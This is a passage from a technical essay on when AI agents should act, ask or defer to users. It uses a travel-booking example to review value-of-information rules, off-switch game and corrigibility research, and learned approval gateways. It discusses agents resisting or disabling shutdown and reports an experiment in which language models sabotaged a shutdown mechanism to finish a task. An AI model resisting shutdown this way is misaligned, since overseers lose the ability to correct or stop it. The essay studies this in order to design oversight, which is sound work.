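All of these rules depend on good probabilities, but conformal prediction and related methods can give a guarantee without them. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses one such method to decide when a robot should ask for help. In the paper's scenario, a robot has to sort items into bins after seeing a few examples, and a carrot could go with the vegetables or with the orange things.

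The robot scores each possible intention and keeps those above a cut-off. It then works out what it would do under each remaining intention. If they all lead to the same action, it acts, and otherwise it asks. For example, it doesn't need to ask whether the person meant "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin.

To set the cut-off, the researchers test candidate values on past scenarios in which the person's intention is known. They keep the values for which a statistical test rules out a risk above the user's chosen limit, such as a 10% chance of a wrong action. The limit then holds with high probability for new scenarios, even if the robot's scores are badly calibrated, in which case the robot just asks more often.

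The guarantee holds on average over scenarios drawn from the same source as the calibration set. An agent that books travel would have to be calibrated on other users' bookings, so the guarantee could fail for one unusual traveller, just as calibration across users could.

The rule for asking also does not account for how much the actions differ in value. Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and there is a 5% chance that the user has to arrive the evening before a wedding. The agent drops that possibility and books the morning flight. If missing the wedding would be as bad as losing £2,000, the expected loss is £100, ten times the cost of asking. Lidard and colleagues let the user limit other kinds of loss, so a developer could give expensive mistakes more weight when setting the cut-off. But the agent would still ask whenever two plausible intentions lead to different tickets, even if the difference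 in value is only £5.

| Rule | Defers when | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Confidence is below a set level | Nothing in general | A threshold tuned for each task and cost |
| Chow's rule | Confidence is below a level set by two costs | Lowest expected cost if all errors are equally bad | Accurate probabilities |
| Learning to defer | The human is more likely to be right | Fewest errors, given enough data | Many cases with right answers and human decisions |
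| Prediction sets | Plausible intentions lead to different actions | A limit on average risk, with high probability | Past scenarios similar to the new ones |
| Value of deferring | The expected gain exceeds the interruption cost | Highest expected utility for this decision | An accurate posterior, and costs on the same scale as utility |

The value of deferring is the best rule for an agent with an explicit posterior, since it is the only rule here that accounts for the stakes of each decision. But it doesn't protect against a bad posterior. A developer can add some protection by measuring the actual losses from the agent's unassisted decisions for past users, as Lidard and colleagues do.

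### Asking a question instead

The value of a clarifying question is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its own choice. Leaving aside the downsides of asking, this value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore an unhelpful answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the fact that the maximum of several straight lines is convex.

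If the user always picks the better option, asking a question also can't lead to a better choice than deferring. So for a single decision, asking beats deferring only when it costs the user less. On the ten-hour trip, a truthful answer to "Is saving an hour worth more than £40 to you?" would be worth the full £80, because the model contains no other unknowns. If answering costs £2 and comparing the flights costs £10, the agent should ask.

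Usually the answer leaves something out, such as the friend who lives near the layover. Bickel shows how to calculate the value of an incomplete answer when everything is normally distributed. If the answer has correlation ρ with the true utility difference, the same formula gives its value, with ρs in place of s. The square of ρ is the share of the variance that the answer removes.

For a flight that looks £100 better, with a standard deviation of £200, deferring is worth £40, or £30 after a £10 interruption. A question that costs £2 to answer compares as follows:

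| Share of the variance the answer removes | Value of the answer | Value after the £2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £8 | £6 |
| 64% | £26 | £24 |
| 81% | £33 | £31 |

The agent should ask only if the answer would remove about four fifths or more of the variance. Even a fairly good question loses much of its value because the agent already leans towards one flight, and a partial answer often won't change its choice. The oil company faces the same problem with a seismic survey that has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value. The survey is worth only 21% as much as perfect information, or $0.84 million, well below its $2 million price. Once one option has at least a 73% chance of being better, an imperfect answer is always worth less than the share of the variance it removes.

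How much a question can reveal depends on whether users can put their preferences into words. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences people can state in advance, such as "under $500, nonstop, arriving before 6pm", from those they form only by looking at the options. It describes a nonstop round trip under $500 as easy to delegate, but not a honeymoon in Japan. A few questions may be enough to choose the flight, but a couple planning the honeymoon need to see some hotels.

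Comparing many options takes the user longer, so deferring a choice among twenty flights might cost £30 instead of £10. For decisions between these extremes, Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a shortlist and let the user choose from it. The agent could also ask a question to shorten the list.

One answer from the user can also help with several decisions. If the user says an hour is worth £60, the agent can use that figure to choose the flight, the airport transfer and the trip home.

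### What an interruption costs

All these comparisons require measuring the burden of an interruption on the same scale as utility. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines the exchange rate as the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of demand on their attention. Its measure of that demand includes the effort of reading a request and deciding how to respond. The paper treats requests with little expected value as more burdensome because the agent could have avoided them.

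The paper also gives the agent an interruption budget, which limits how many questions it may ask and so changes which decisions are worth handing back. Suppose deferring would be worth £80 for the flight, £35 for the hotel and £15 for the seat. If each interruption costs £10, all three decisions are worth handing back. But if the user will tolerate only one interruption per trip, the agent should save it for the flight.

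An agent can answer some questions without the user. For example, a travel agent that can see the user's calendar should look there before asking when a meeting ends. *CASEL* (2026) has the agent choose among six options: acting, checking first, trying the action in a safe copy of the environment, asking, seeking approval and abstaining. The agent picks the option that minimizes the sum of expected harm (the probability of a failure times its consequence), computation and interaction.

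An agent may need the user's approval even when it already knows what the user wants. For example, it may be sure that the user wants a £2,000 ticket but still need permission to spend the money. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that an answer has no informational value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of later actions.

### When a mistake can be undone

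If the user can cheaply correct a mistake, the agent has less reason to defer. Suppose the user can cancel the ten-hour flight for £20 in fees and trouble, so a wrong booking costs that much instead of £100 or £300. The chance of a wrong booking is still 45%, so the expected loss falls from £80 to £9, and the agent should buy the ticket.

This works only if the user notices the mistake in time. If the user checks the booking only half the time, the expected loss is about £45, and the agent should defer after all.

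Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for corrections in their rule by treating the user's reaction as information. The agent compares the value of asking first with the value of acting, possibly being corrected, and acting again. In their tests on ambiguous questions, their method was the only one that asked for less help overall once users could correct its answers.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what can be restored or compensated afterwards. By default, its software seeks confirmation before actions in the three less reversible classes. The paper warns that an action can do serious harm before compensation arrives. For example, a traveller might get a refund but only after missing a funeral.

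Some systems instead use a fixed list of actions that need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, instructs a language model to require human approval before purchases, form submissions and emails, and to be cautious when unsure. Under this rule, the travel agent would interrupt the user for both the £8 decision and the £80 one. That is wasteful if the only doubt is about the user's preferences, but a final check can also catch a wrong date or a fraudulent website, which a posterior over the value of an hour doesn't cover. A sensible design would use the value of deferring for ordinary choices and require approval above a spending limit.

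### Deferring early enough

An agent that books a whole trip makes a series of decisions, and each one limits the next. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an unchecked assumption at the second step becomes the basis for everything that follows, usually without any record of it. If the agent wrongly assumes that the user wants to stay near the conference, it may book a hotel, a transfer and two dinners there before the user sees the plan.

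The agent's confidence at each step is a poor guide to whether the whole trip will be right. If it is 90% sure of each of five bookings, the chance that all five are right is 59% when the errors are independent, but 90% when they all depend on one assumption about the location. Lin and colleagues show that calibration at each step doesn't imply calibration over the whole task, and argue that a confidence score at the end comes too late. The agent needs to know at each point whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

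Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured how quickly information loses its value. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), they propose that

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the work that already depends on the missing information and can't be undone. If deferring would have been worth £80 at the start and the agent has irrevocably committed 60% of the trip, it is worth at most £32.

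To test this, the researchers took 84 tasks with a missing detail and supplied the detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. Each model had three attempts at a task, and the score was the share of cases with at least one success. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with online tools, models scored 80% when given the goal from the start and 40% when they never received it. They scored 78% when the goal was supplied after 10% of the steps and 50% when it was supplied after 30%. By 70%, supplying it no longer helped. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly. Models scored 46% when given these details after 10% of the steps, 36% after half the steps, and 33% without them.

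Other benchmarks gave less support for asking early. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair software, models given the goal after 90% of the steps still scored 71%, compared with 46% without it. This is probably because a model can rewrite code, so less of its work is irreversible. On simulated office tasks, the timing of the goal made no reliable difference, perhaps because the models rarely succeeded. The strongest result comes from only 18 combinations of task and model. The claim in the paper's abstract that late answers are worse than none doesn't hold across the three benchmarks.

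If the agent asks as early as possible, it may ask about something it would soon have found out for itself. The best time to defer is usually just before the first step that depends on the answer and is hard to undo. The travel agent, for example, should ask about the destination and dates before it books anything, but about the seat only after it has chosen the flight.

Within that limit, the agent can wait for a convenient moment. Horvitz found that people took longer to accept scheduling help when an email was longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. If an airline will hold a fare for 24 hours, a travel agent can wait until the user's meeting is over. If the fare expires in ten minutes and the value of deferring to the user is £80, the agent should interrupt the meeting unless the interruption would cost the user more than £80.

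## Does uncertainty about preferences ensure that an agent defers?

If the user always picks the better option, letting them decide can't make the expected outcome worse. Some researchers therefore hope that an agent will need no special rule to leave people in control, as long as it is uncertain about what they want. The argument is valid under its assumptions, but an uncertain agent can still calculate that it should not defer.

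### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that a person can switch off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The paper's robot instead aims to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is.

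The robot is considering one action. It can take the action immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a user already has a ticket for a connecting flight, and the travel agent finds a direct flight. The agent can change the booking without asking, leave it alone, or propose the change and let the user approve or refuse. The agent assigns a 60% probability to the change making the user £100 better off and a 40% probability to it making them £100 worse off. Changing the booking is worth £20 on average, and leaving it alone is worth nothing. If the user always decides correctly, proposing the change is worth £60 on average, because they approve it only when it helps. Deferring is therefore worth £40 more than the best alternative.

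With a user like this, the gain is the value of deferring, which here equals the smaller of two amounts:

gain from deferring = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

where U is the utility of acting. The first amount is the benefit that the agent would miss by never acting (£60 here), and the second is the harm it would do by always acting (£40). Both are positive whenever the agent thinks the action might help and might harm. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the change would help, deferring would still gain £1.

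The argument assumes that the user's answer depends on what the change is worth to them. If the user approved half of all proposals at random, proposing this one would be worth only £10, and the agent would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random refusal to a lightning strike, which might also turn a robot off but gives no evidence about whether its plan was good.

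### When the user makes mistakes

A person's decision to switch an agent off is usually better informed than a random event, such as lightning hitting the switch, but it is still imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is in no position to correct it, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

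For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain from deferring = s² · r − |m| · P(overruled)

where r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and P(overruled) is the chance that the user rejects the agent's best guess. The second term is what the user would lose if they overruled the agent just as often but at random. The first term is the benefit of overruling it more often when it is wrong.

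Suppose the direct flight looks £100 better, with a standard deviation of £200, and the user's choice noise also has a standard deviation of £200. The first term is £53. The user refuses the change 36% of the time, so the second term is £36. Deferring therefore gains £53 − £36 = £17. If the user made no mistakes, deferring would gain £40.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about the shape of the agent's beliefs and the user's errors. They treat a user who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences. Standard game theory then applies, because with only two possible answers, the wrong one is what a rational player with the opposite preferences would choose. To decide whether to defer, the agent needs only five numbers: the chance that the action helps, the average gain if it does, the average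 loss if it doesn't, and the user's chance of deciding correctly in each of those two cases.

In the example with a 60% chance of a £100 gain, suppose the user approves 90% of good changes and refuses 70% of bad ones. The agent can then expect 0.6 × 0.9 × £100 − 0.4 × 0.3 × £100 = £42 from deferring, which is more than the £20 it would get by acting. If the agent were 95% sure that the change would help, deferring would be worth £84 and acting £90, so the agent would no longer ask.

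Apart from the interruption itself, deferring can be worse for an agent that would otherwise act only if the user wrongly refuses good changes. Approving bad changes reduces the benefit of deferring but at most cancels it. A user who approves everything without reading gets the same bookings as if the agent had never asked.

### An agent that learns from comparisons

Both versions of the game give the agent its beliefs about the person. Benavoli and colleagues, whose risotto example appeared earlier, have the agent learn them. They use a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends the other a message, in this case a set of pairwise comparisons. The agent fits a Gaussian process to the comparisons and then considers replacing the status quo, such as the person's best recipe so far, with a new option. It can make the change, do nothing or defer. If it defers, the person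 decides with the same kind of noise as in their comparisons.

The result depends on whether the person makes errors and whether the agent is uncertain:

- If the person makes no errors and the agent is certain, deferring is exactly as good as the agent's best alternative.
- If the person sometimes errs and the agent is certain, deferring is never the best choice.
- If the person makes no errors and the agent is uncertain, deferring is always the best choice.
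- If the person sometimes errs and the agent is uncertain, the answer depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty.

Their formula for the last case gives the following gains from deferring when the direct flight looks £100 better:

| Agent's standard deviation | No choice noise | Noise of £200 | Noise of £400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 (certain) | £0 | −£31 | −£40 |
| £50 | £0.42 | −£27 | −£38 |
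| £200 | £40 | £17 | −£6 |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for an agent to defer to someone who makes mistakes, but it isn't sufficient. When its uncertainty has a standard deviation of £200, the agent defers to a user with noise of £200 but not to one with noise of £400.

The result for agents that are certain of a user's preferences depends only on the posterior having no spread, so it also applies to an agent whose point estimate is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate people's utilities with models that give only point predictions.

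Adding a communication cost makes deferring harder to justify. An agent that is certain of the user's preferences then never defers, even to a person who makes no errors, because it believes it already knows the answer. For an uncertain agent, the communication cost works like any other interruption cost. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their off switch shouldn't penalise the agent for sending messages. That is poor advice for a travel agent, because reading a message takes the user's time whether or not the agent accounts for it, and an agent with no penalty for messages would ask about every seat if it thought the user made no errors.

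Their measure of the cost is also somewhat arbitrary. It is a fraction of the size of the status quo's utility, so adding a constant to every utility would change the cost without changing any preference. Measuring both the cost and the utilities in pounds, as the travel agent does, avoids this problem.

### The simulation

Benavoli and colleagues tested how accurately the agent has to compute its posterior. They drew 1,000 utility functions from a Gaussian process and generated 30 noisy comparisons from each. Four versions of the agent then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. One used only the most probable utility function, which is equivalent to training an ordinary neural network. The other three estimated a full posterior using the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation, or samples from the exact skewed distribution.

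The agent with the point estimate never deferred. The other three agents made similar decisions, and the one using exact sampling came closest to the best possible decisions. The Laplace approximation's errors can be large after a single comparison, but they apparently mattered little here. Benavoli and colleagues take this to mean that approximating the uncertainty is much better than ignoring it.

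The simulation supports that conclusion only under favourable conditions. The proof already implies that an agent using a point estimate fails to defer, so the simulation could only confirm this. In the model, the agent also knows the distribution the utilities are drawn from, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. They counted how often each agent made each decision but did not report how much the wrong decisions reduced utility. And thirty comparisons are many more than most travel agents will have.

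An agent that defers can also make poor proposals. In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy of proposing whatever the user is most likely to accept. If the agent knows the user's utilities and the user makes no errors, an agent following this strategy treats every improvement as equally good. A travel agent using it might propose a flight that is £1 better instead of one that is £100 better, and the user would approve it. Benavoli and colleagues call this strategy "corporate" because it generates many messages, and companies that charge for use profit from them.

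### Uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns

The incentive to defer disappears as the agent becomes certain. In the table, when the user's noise is £200, reducing the agent's standard deviation from £200 to £50 turns a £17 gain from deferring into a £27 loss. With noise of £100, the agent stops deferring once its standard deviation falls below about £107, even if interruptions are free.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot's disobedience can be good for the person. In their model, the person gives an order in every round, and the robot learns the person's preferences from these orders and decides whether to follow each one. If the person sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its posterior over those preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. For instance, a user who accidentally selects a flight on the wrong date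 would want the travel agent to notice. In simulations with ten options and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

A decline in obedience is harmless if the robot's model is right. When Milli and colleagues left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. Extra features make learning harder for a travel agent with few bookings, though, because each one adds a weight to learn.

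One proposed test for missing features has the robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the weights that best explain that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying. For example, suppose an agent compares three flights only by price. No weight on price makes the middle-priced one best, so a user who picks it probably cares about a feature the agent leaves out.

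This test uses a point estimate, which seems to conflict with the findings of Benavoli and colleagues, but Milli's robot has already received an order and only has to decide whether to follow it. Weights that explain a single order are easy to find, so the best-fitting point estimate usually agrees with the order. A travel agent that hasn't yet asked has no order to follow, and a point estimate gives it no reason to ask for one.

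*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant that infers goals only from a person's actions can also remain unsure which goal is right. For example, if the cheapest flight is always also the shortest, choosing it doesn't reveal whether the person wants to save money or time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated what happens when a designer tries to preserve deference by keeping an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Their robot received a noisy signal of what a customer wanted, and it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Making it distrust the signal strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more options.

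### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

An agent can be uncertain about a person's preferences and still fail to consider the possibility that matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a robot that has a 10% chance of containing a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

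The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. The error reverses a sign, so a faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain, but both values are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. This results in a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The person's advice cannot make up for that, because the best possible result is only 2.

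An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since the faulty robot sees no reason to stop. If the robot must always obey the switch, the person can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that starts the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9.

Carey doesn't think this settles the matter, because a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the switch. Giving the robot a large reward for being off makes even a working robot shut itself down. A reward exactly equal to what it would get by staying on makes it indifferent, but then it will avoid the switch for any small benefit.

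Milli and colleagues' test can also miss such errors. Carey imagines a robot that cannot distinguish between two actions and always performs the worse one. An agent that books travel might record refundable and non-refundable tickets as the same product. It would predict the user's purchases perfectly, pass the test, and then start buying non-refundable ones.

Making the agent uncertain about its own prior and programming would help with errors the designer thought of. But Carey argues that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities isn't feasible. The agent would have to use approximations, which would also need to be free of serious errors.

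*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The off-switch argument treats the user's decision as free information, which can't hurt an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. An agent that follows other principles may lack this guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate Bayesian methods already work well enough to be useful, but they accept that nobody yet knows how to make an agent keep updating its beliefs properly over time.

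Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide. It is desirable for a travel agent to check the user's calendar instead of interrupting them, as long as the user can still cancel the booking.

### When the agent knows something the user does not

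In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system they have, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

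| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user's best answers stay the same, but the average payoff rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore requires the agent to act without asking half the time, even though both want the same outcome and the user makes no mistakes.

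If the user knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss. Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can also do so if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they show that partial measures, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange a limited message, sometimes make it best for the agent to defer less often. The extra information allows a better plan, which may include more cases in which the agent acts alone.

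For a choice between two flights, this objection is fairly weak because the agent can tell the user that a connection is tight or that a strike is likely. The objection matters more when a decision depends on hundreds of facts that the user has no time to read. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief undermine their guarantee and leave the problem to future work.

### Learned deference or a fixed rule

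An agent can follow a fixed rule that certain decisions always go to the user, instead of calculating when to defer. The case for calculating is that the agent can send the user the decisions that matter, stop asking about preferences it has learned, and account for how well the user decides. A fixed rule does none of this, but it doesn't depend on the posterior being right.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that learned deference can easily fail. An agent that would always defer in the original game may not do so if the game repeats, the person makes errors or feedback has a cost. But the paper suggests that agents that almost always defer may still protect people from the worst outcomes. For example, an agent with an accurate posterior and an interruption cost of £10 acts alone only when it expects to gain less than £10 by deferring. A fixed rule helps when the posterior is wrong,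 which is mainly when the worst outcomes are a danger.

Suppose the agent calculates that asking about a £2,000 ticket is worth £1, and an interruption costs £10. By this calculation, asking loses £9. But the agent may have a hidden fault that would make it buy a useless ticket, and the user would catch the mistake if asked. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 0.45%. For a £100 ticket, the chance would have to be above 9%. This is a good reason to require approval for expensive purchases, but not for every purchase.

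For shutdown instructions, Benavoli and colleagues also favour a fixed rule. They considered giving the agent a bonus for complying, but other gains can outweigh any finite bonus. If complying is worth £1,000 to the agent and each booking it could make by staying on is worth £50, it will comply when 10 bookings remain but not when 30 do. They therefore rank options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and use the task's utility only to break ties. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a similar ranking that puts deference and access to the off switch above the task, and proves that this works in a single round of Garber's game. Such a ranking can lead to worse results, as in the file example, where an agent that always deferred would get an average of 1 instead of 1.75.

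Benavoli and colleagues also explain why the agent should not have to learn this priority from examples. If the data don't record whether the user gave a shutdown instruction, the agent learns only whether people more often preferred it on or off. It may then resist shutting down when told to, or shut itself down when nobody asked.

Fixed rules work best when they are clear. "Shut down when told" is easy to interpret, and designers can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot who can take over from the autopilot. A strict rule against ever risking a death, however, would forbid a robot from driving at all. An agent that books travel can follow "ask before spending more than £500" exactly, but "ask about anything important" still requires the agent to work out what matters to the user.

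The rule also needs enforcing, because a written instruction is weak protection. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. Carey recommends a small, separate module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough to verify. For a travel agent, this could be a payment service that rejects any purchase above £500 without the user's approval.

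The off-switch game makes the two approaches look more opposed than they are, because it treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move. A travel agent can pick a seat without asking and still let the user change it. The agent can therefore learn when to ask, while fixed rules protect the user's ability to cancel a booking, set a spending limit or turn the agent off. The spending limit shouldn't be so low that the user gets too many requests and approves them all without reading them.

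## How well do agents decide when to act and when to ask?

A £500 spending limit is easy to enforce, but the designer has to guess which purchases a user wants to be asked about. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes that the agent instead learn this from the user's approvals and refusals.

### Learning what a supervisor will approve

Ou's system is a gateway, a program that checks each action an agent proposes before the action runs. For a travel agent, the actions might include searching for flights, holding a refundable fare and paying for a non-refundable one. A Gaussian process estimates how acceptable each action is to the person supervising the agent. If f(x) is the acceptability of action x, the supervisor approves it with probability Φ(f(x)). The gateway doesn't know f(x), but it has an estimate μ with a standard deviation σ, so it predicts

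P(approve) = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

The gateway allows an action if the predicted chance of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the chance is below a lower one, and asks the supervisor in between. Suppose the thresholds are 85% and 15%, and μ is 1.5. If σ is 0.5, the predicted chance of approval is 91% and the gateway allows the action. If σ is 2, the chance falls to 75% and the gateway asks.

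An approval is like a pairwise choice in which the second option is always the supervisor's own standard of acceptable risk. Approving a flight shows that it is good enough, which choosing between two flights does not. But approvals don't show which of two acceptable flights is better, so a user who approves a £340 ticket might have preferred one at £300. And if a supervisor starts to approve more often, the gateway can't easily distinguish better proposals from a lower standard.

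Ou expects the standard to drift, typically from caution towards trust, so the gateway gives old answers less weight. Its kernel includes the factor exp(−|t − t′|/λ), where t and t′ are the times of two decisions. If λ is 200 decisions, this factor is 0.37 for an answer from 200 decisions ago and 0.05 for one from 600 ago. The kernel also measures how similar two actions and their contexts are, so if the supervisor refuses to let the agent delete a database table, the gateway also becomes more cautious about emptying one.

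Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor who judged 18 tools in a range of contexts. The supervisor's trust grew over time, then reset halfway through the 1,500 decisions. After learning from 560 decisions, the gateway handled 68% of the next 490 without asking. It was right on 97.3% of those it handled, and its rate of wrongly allowing an action was 2.4%. A version that learned about each tool separately handled all 490 without asking but was right only 69% of the time, mostly because it blocked actions the supervisor would have approved. Most of the gateway's accuracy therefore came from applying each of the supervisor's answers to similar actions.

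The gateway made 508 queries over the last 940 decisions, which is more than one for every two decisions. Ou also reports that the gateway sent 32% to 36% of decisions to the supervisor, which would mean only about 315 queries, and doesn't explain the difference. Both rates are well above Ou's target of 10–15%.

The expected calibration error was 0.19, so the predicted chance of approval was off by about 19 percentage points on average. The gateway could still decide accurately because its predictions usually fell on the correct side of the thresholds. Its predictions were underconfident for actions unlike earlier ones, which tends to cause needless questions rather than wrong approvals.

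Ou also tested whether asking about uncertain cases helped the gateway learn faster. With the same number of queries, its accuracy near the boundary was 76.5% when it asked about cases between the thresholds and 78.4% when it asked about random ones. Ou attributes this to the gateway no longer asking about a type of action once it becomes confident, so it can miss a mistake or a change in the supervisor's standard. Without the sudden reset, random queries still did better (83.9% against 80.6%), so the reset was not the main cause.

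Another reason may be that the gateway doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from choice noise, so it also asks when the supervisor is torn and the answer would teach it nothing. Ou suggests trying a rule based on information gain that also allows for forgetting. Asking when unsure didn't speed up learning, but the differences were small and varied between runs, so the results don't establish that random queries are better.

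No real users took part, and Ou knows of no public dataset that follows one supervisor's approvals over time. Apart from a hidden veto on some risky actions, the simulated supervisor followed the formula that the gateway assumes, which made the test easy. The gateway also needs a lot of data. A busy coding agent may soon take 560 actions, but a travel agent that seeks approval for four bookings a year would need 140 years to reach that number.

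### Comparing a question's value with its cost

The gateway asks when it can't predict the answer, even if little depends on it. Dong and colleagues built an agent that asks only when it estimates that a question's benefit outweighs the burden of asking it. Its language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, proposes several questions with a fixed set of answers, and estimates how much each would improve the agent's choice. The agent asks the best question, then repeats the process until none is worth asking.

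The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and buying a product from a vague request. They compared the new agent with others that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever they felt unsure, or stopped at a confidence threshold. By their count, the new agent matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the number of questions and the threshold for the other agents. They counted some narrow losses as matches. For example, when the penalty for asking was high, the new agent scored 0.52 on the shopping task with GPT-4.1, while the agent that asked nothing scored 0.54.

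In one example, the agent required more confidence before answering when a correct answer was worth more. Correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. The agent stopped after eight questions about the animal, when it was only 55% confident, and guessed correctly. In the medical case, it was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions but kept asking, and changed its answer to constipation after 13. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have given the first diagnosis, which was wrong.

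The flight task resembles the experiment by Qiu and colleagues. The agent sees five of a simulated user's earlier choices, can ask questions, and then picks one of three new flights. Scores are the value of the chosen flight minus the cost of the questions:

| Model | Cost per question | No questions | Best other agent | Value-based agent | Questions asked by the value-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
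| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.1 |

With GPT-4.1, the value-based agent needed 1.5 questions to choose flights as good as those another agent chose after four. Some of this benefit probably comes from picking better questions rather than from deciding when to stop, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

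The agent's estimates of how much a question was worth were sometimes too high or too low. In the guessing games with Gemini, it scored −0.96 when the penalty was 0.20 per question, whereas asking nothing scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would do at least as well on average as one that asked nothing, so this agent must have overvalued them. On flights, the agent with GPT-4.1 undervalued its questions. With a penalty of 0.05, it asked too few and scored 0.25. It would have scored 0.28 at that penalty if it had asked as many as it did when the penalty was 0.01. The agent looks only one question ahead, which may partly explain why it undervalued them.

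The costs were also numbers the researchers chose, and nobody measured how much the questions bothered a user.

Estimating these values takes many calls to a language model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. At each step, the model reports one number for its confidence in the next action and another for its uncertainty about the request. A shopping agent may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the user never mentioned a size, and it should ask only in the second case. Matsnev tested agents on tasks where half left out a necessary detail, and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed and needless questions. On simulated household tasks, averaged over five models including GPT-5.1, the method's F1 was 73% higher than that of one method that reports a single confidence score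 and 36% higher than that of another.

### Asking when the answer cannot matter

An agent may not need every missing detail. If a direct flight costs £30 for each hour saved, the agent can book it without knowing whether an hour is worth £50 or £70 to the user. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases. A model should act if one option is acceptable under every possible preference. If some options meet the requirements but none of them is acceptable under every preference, it should ask. If nothing meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

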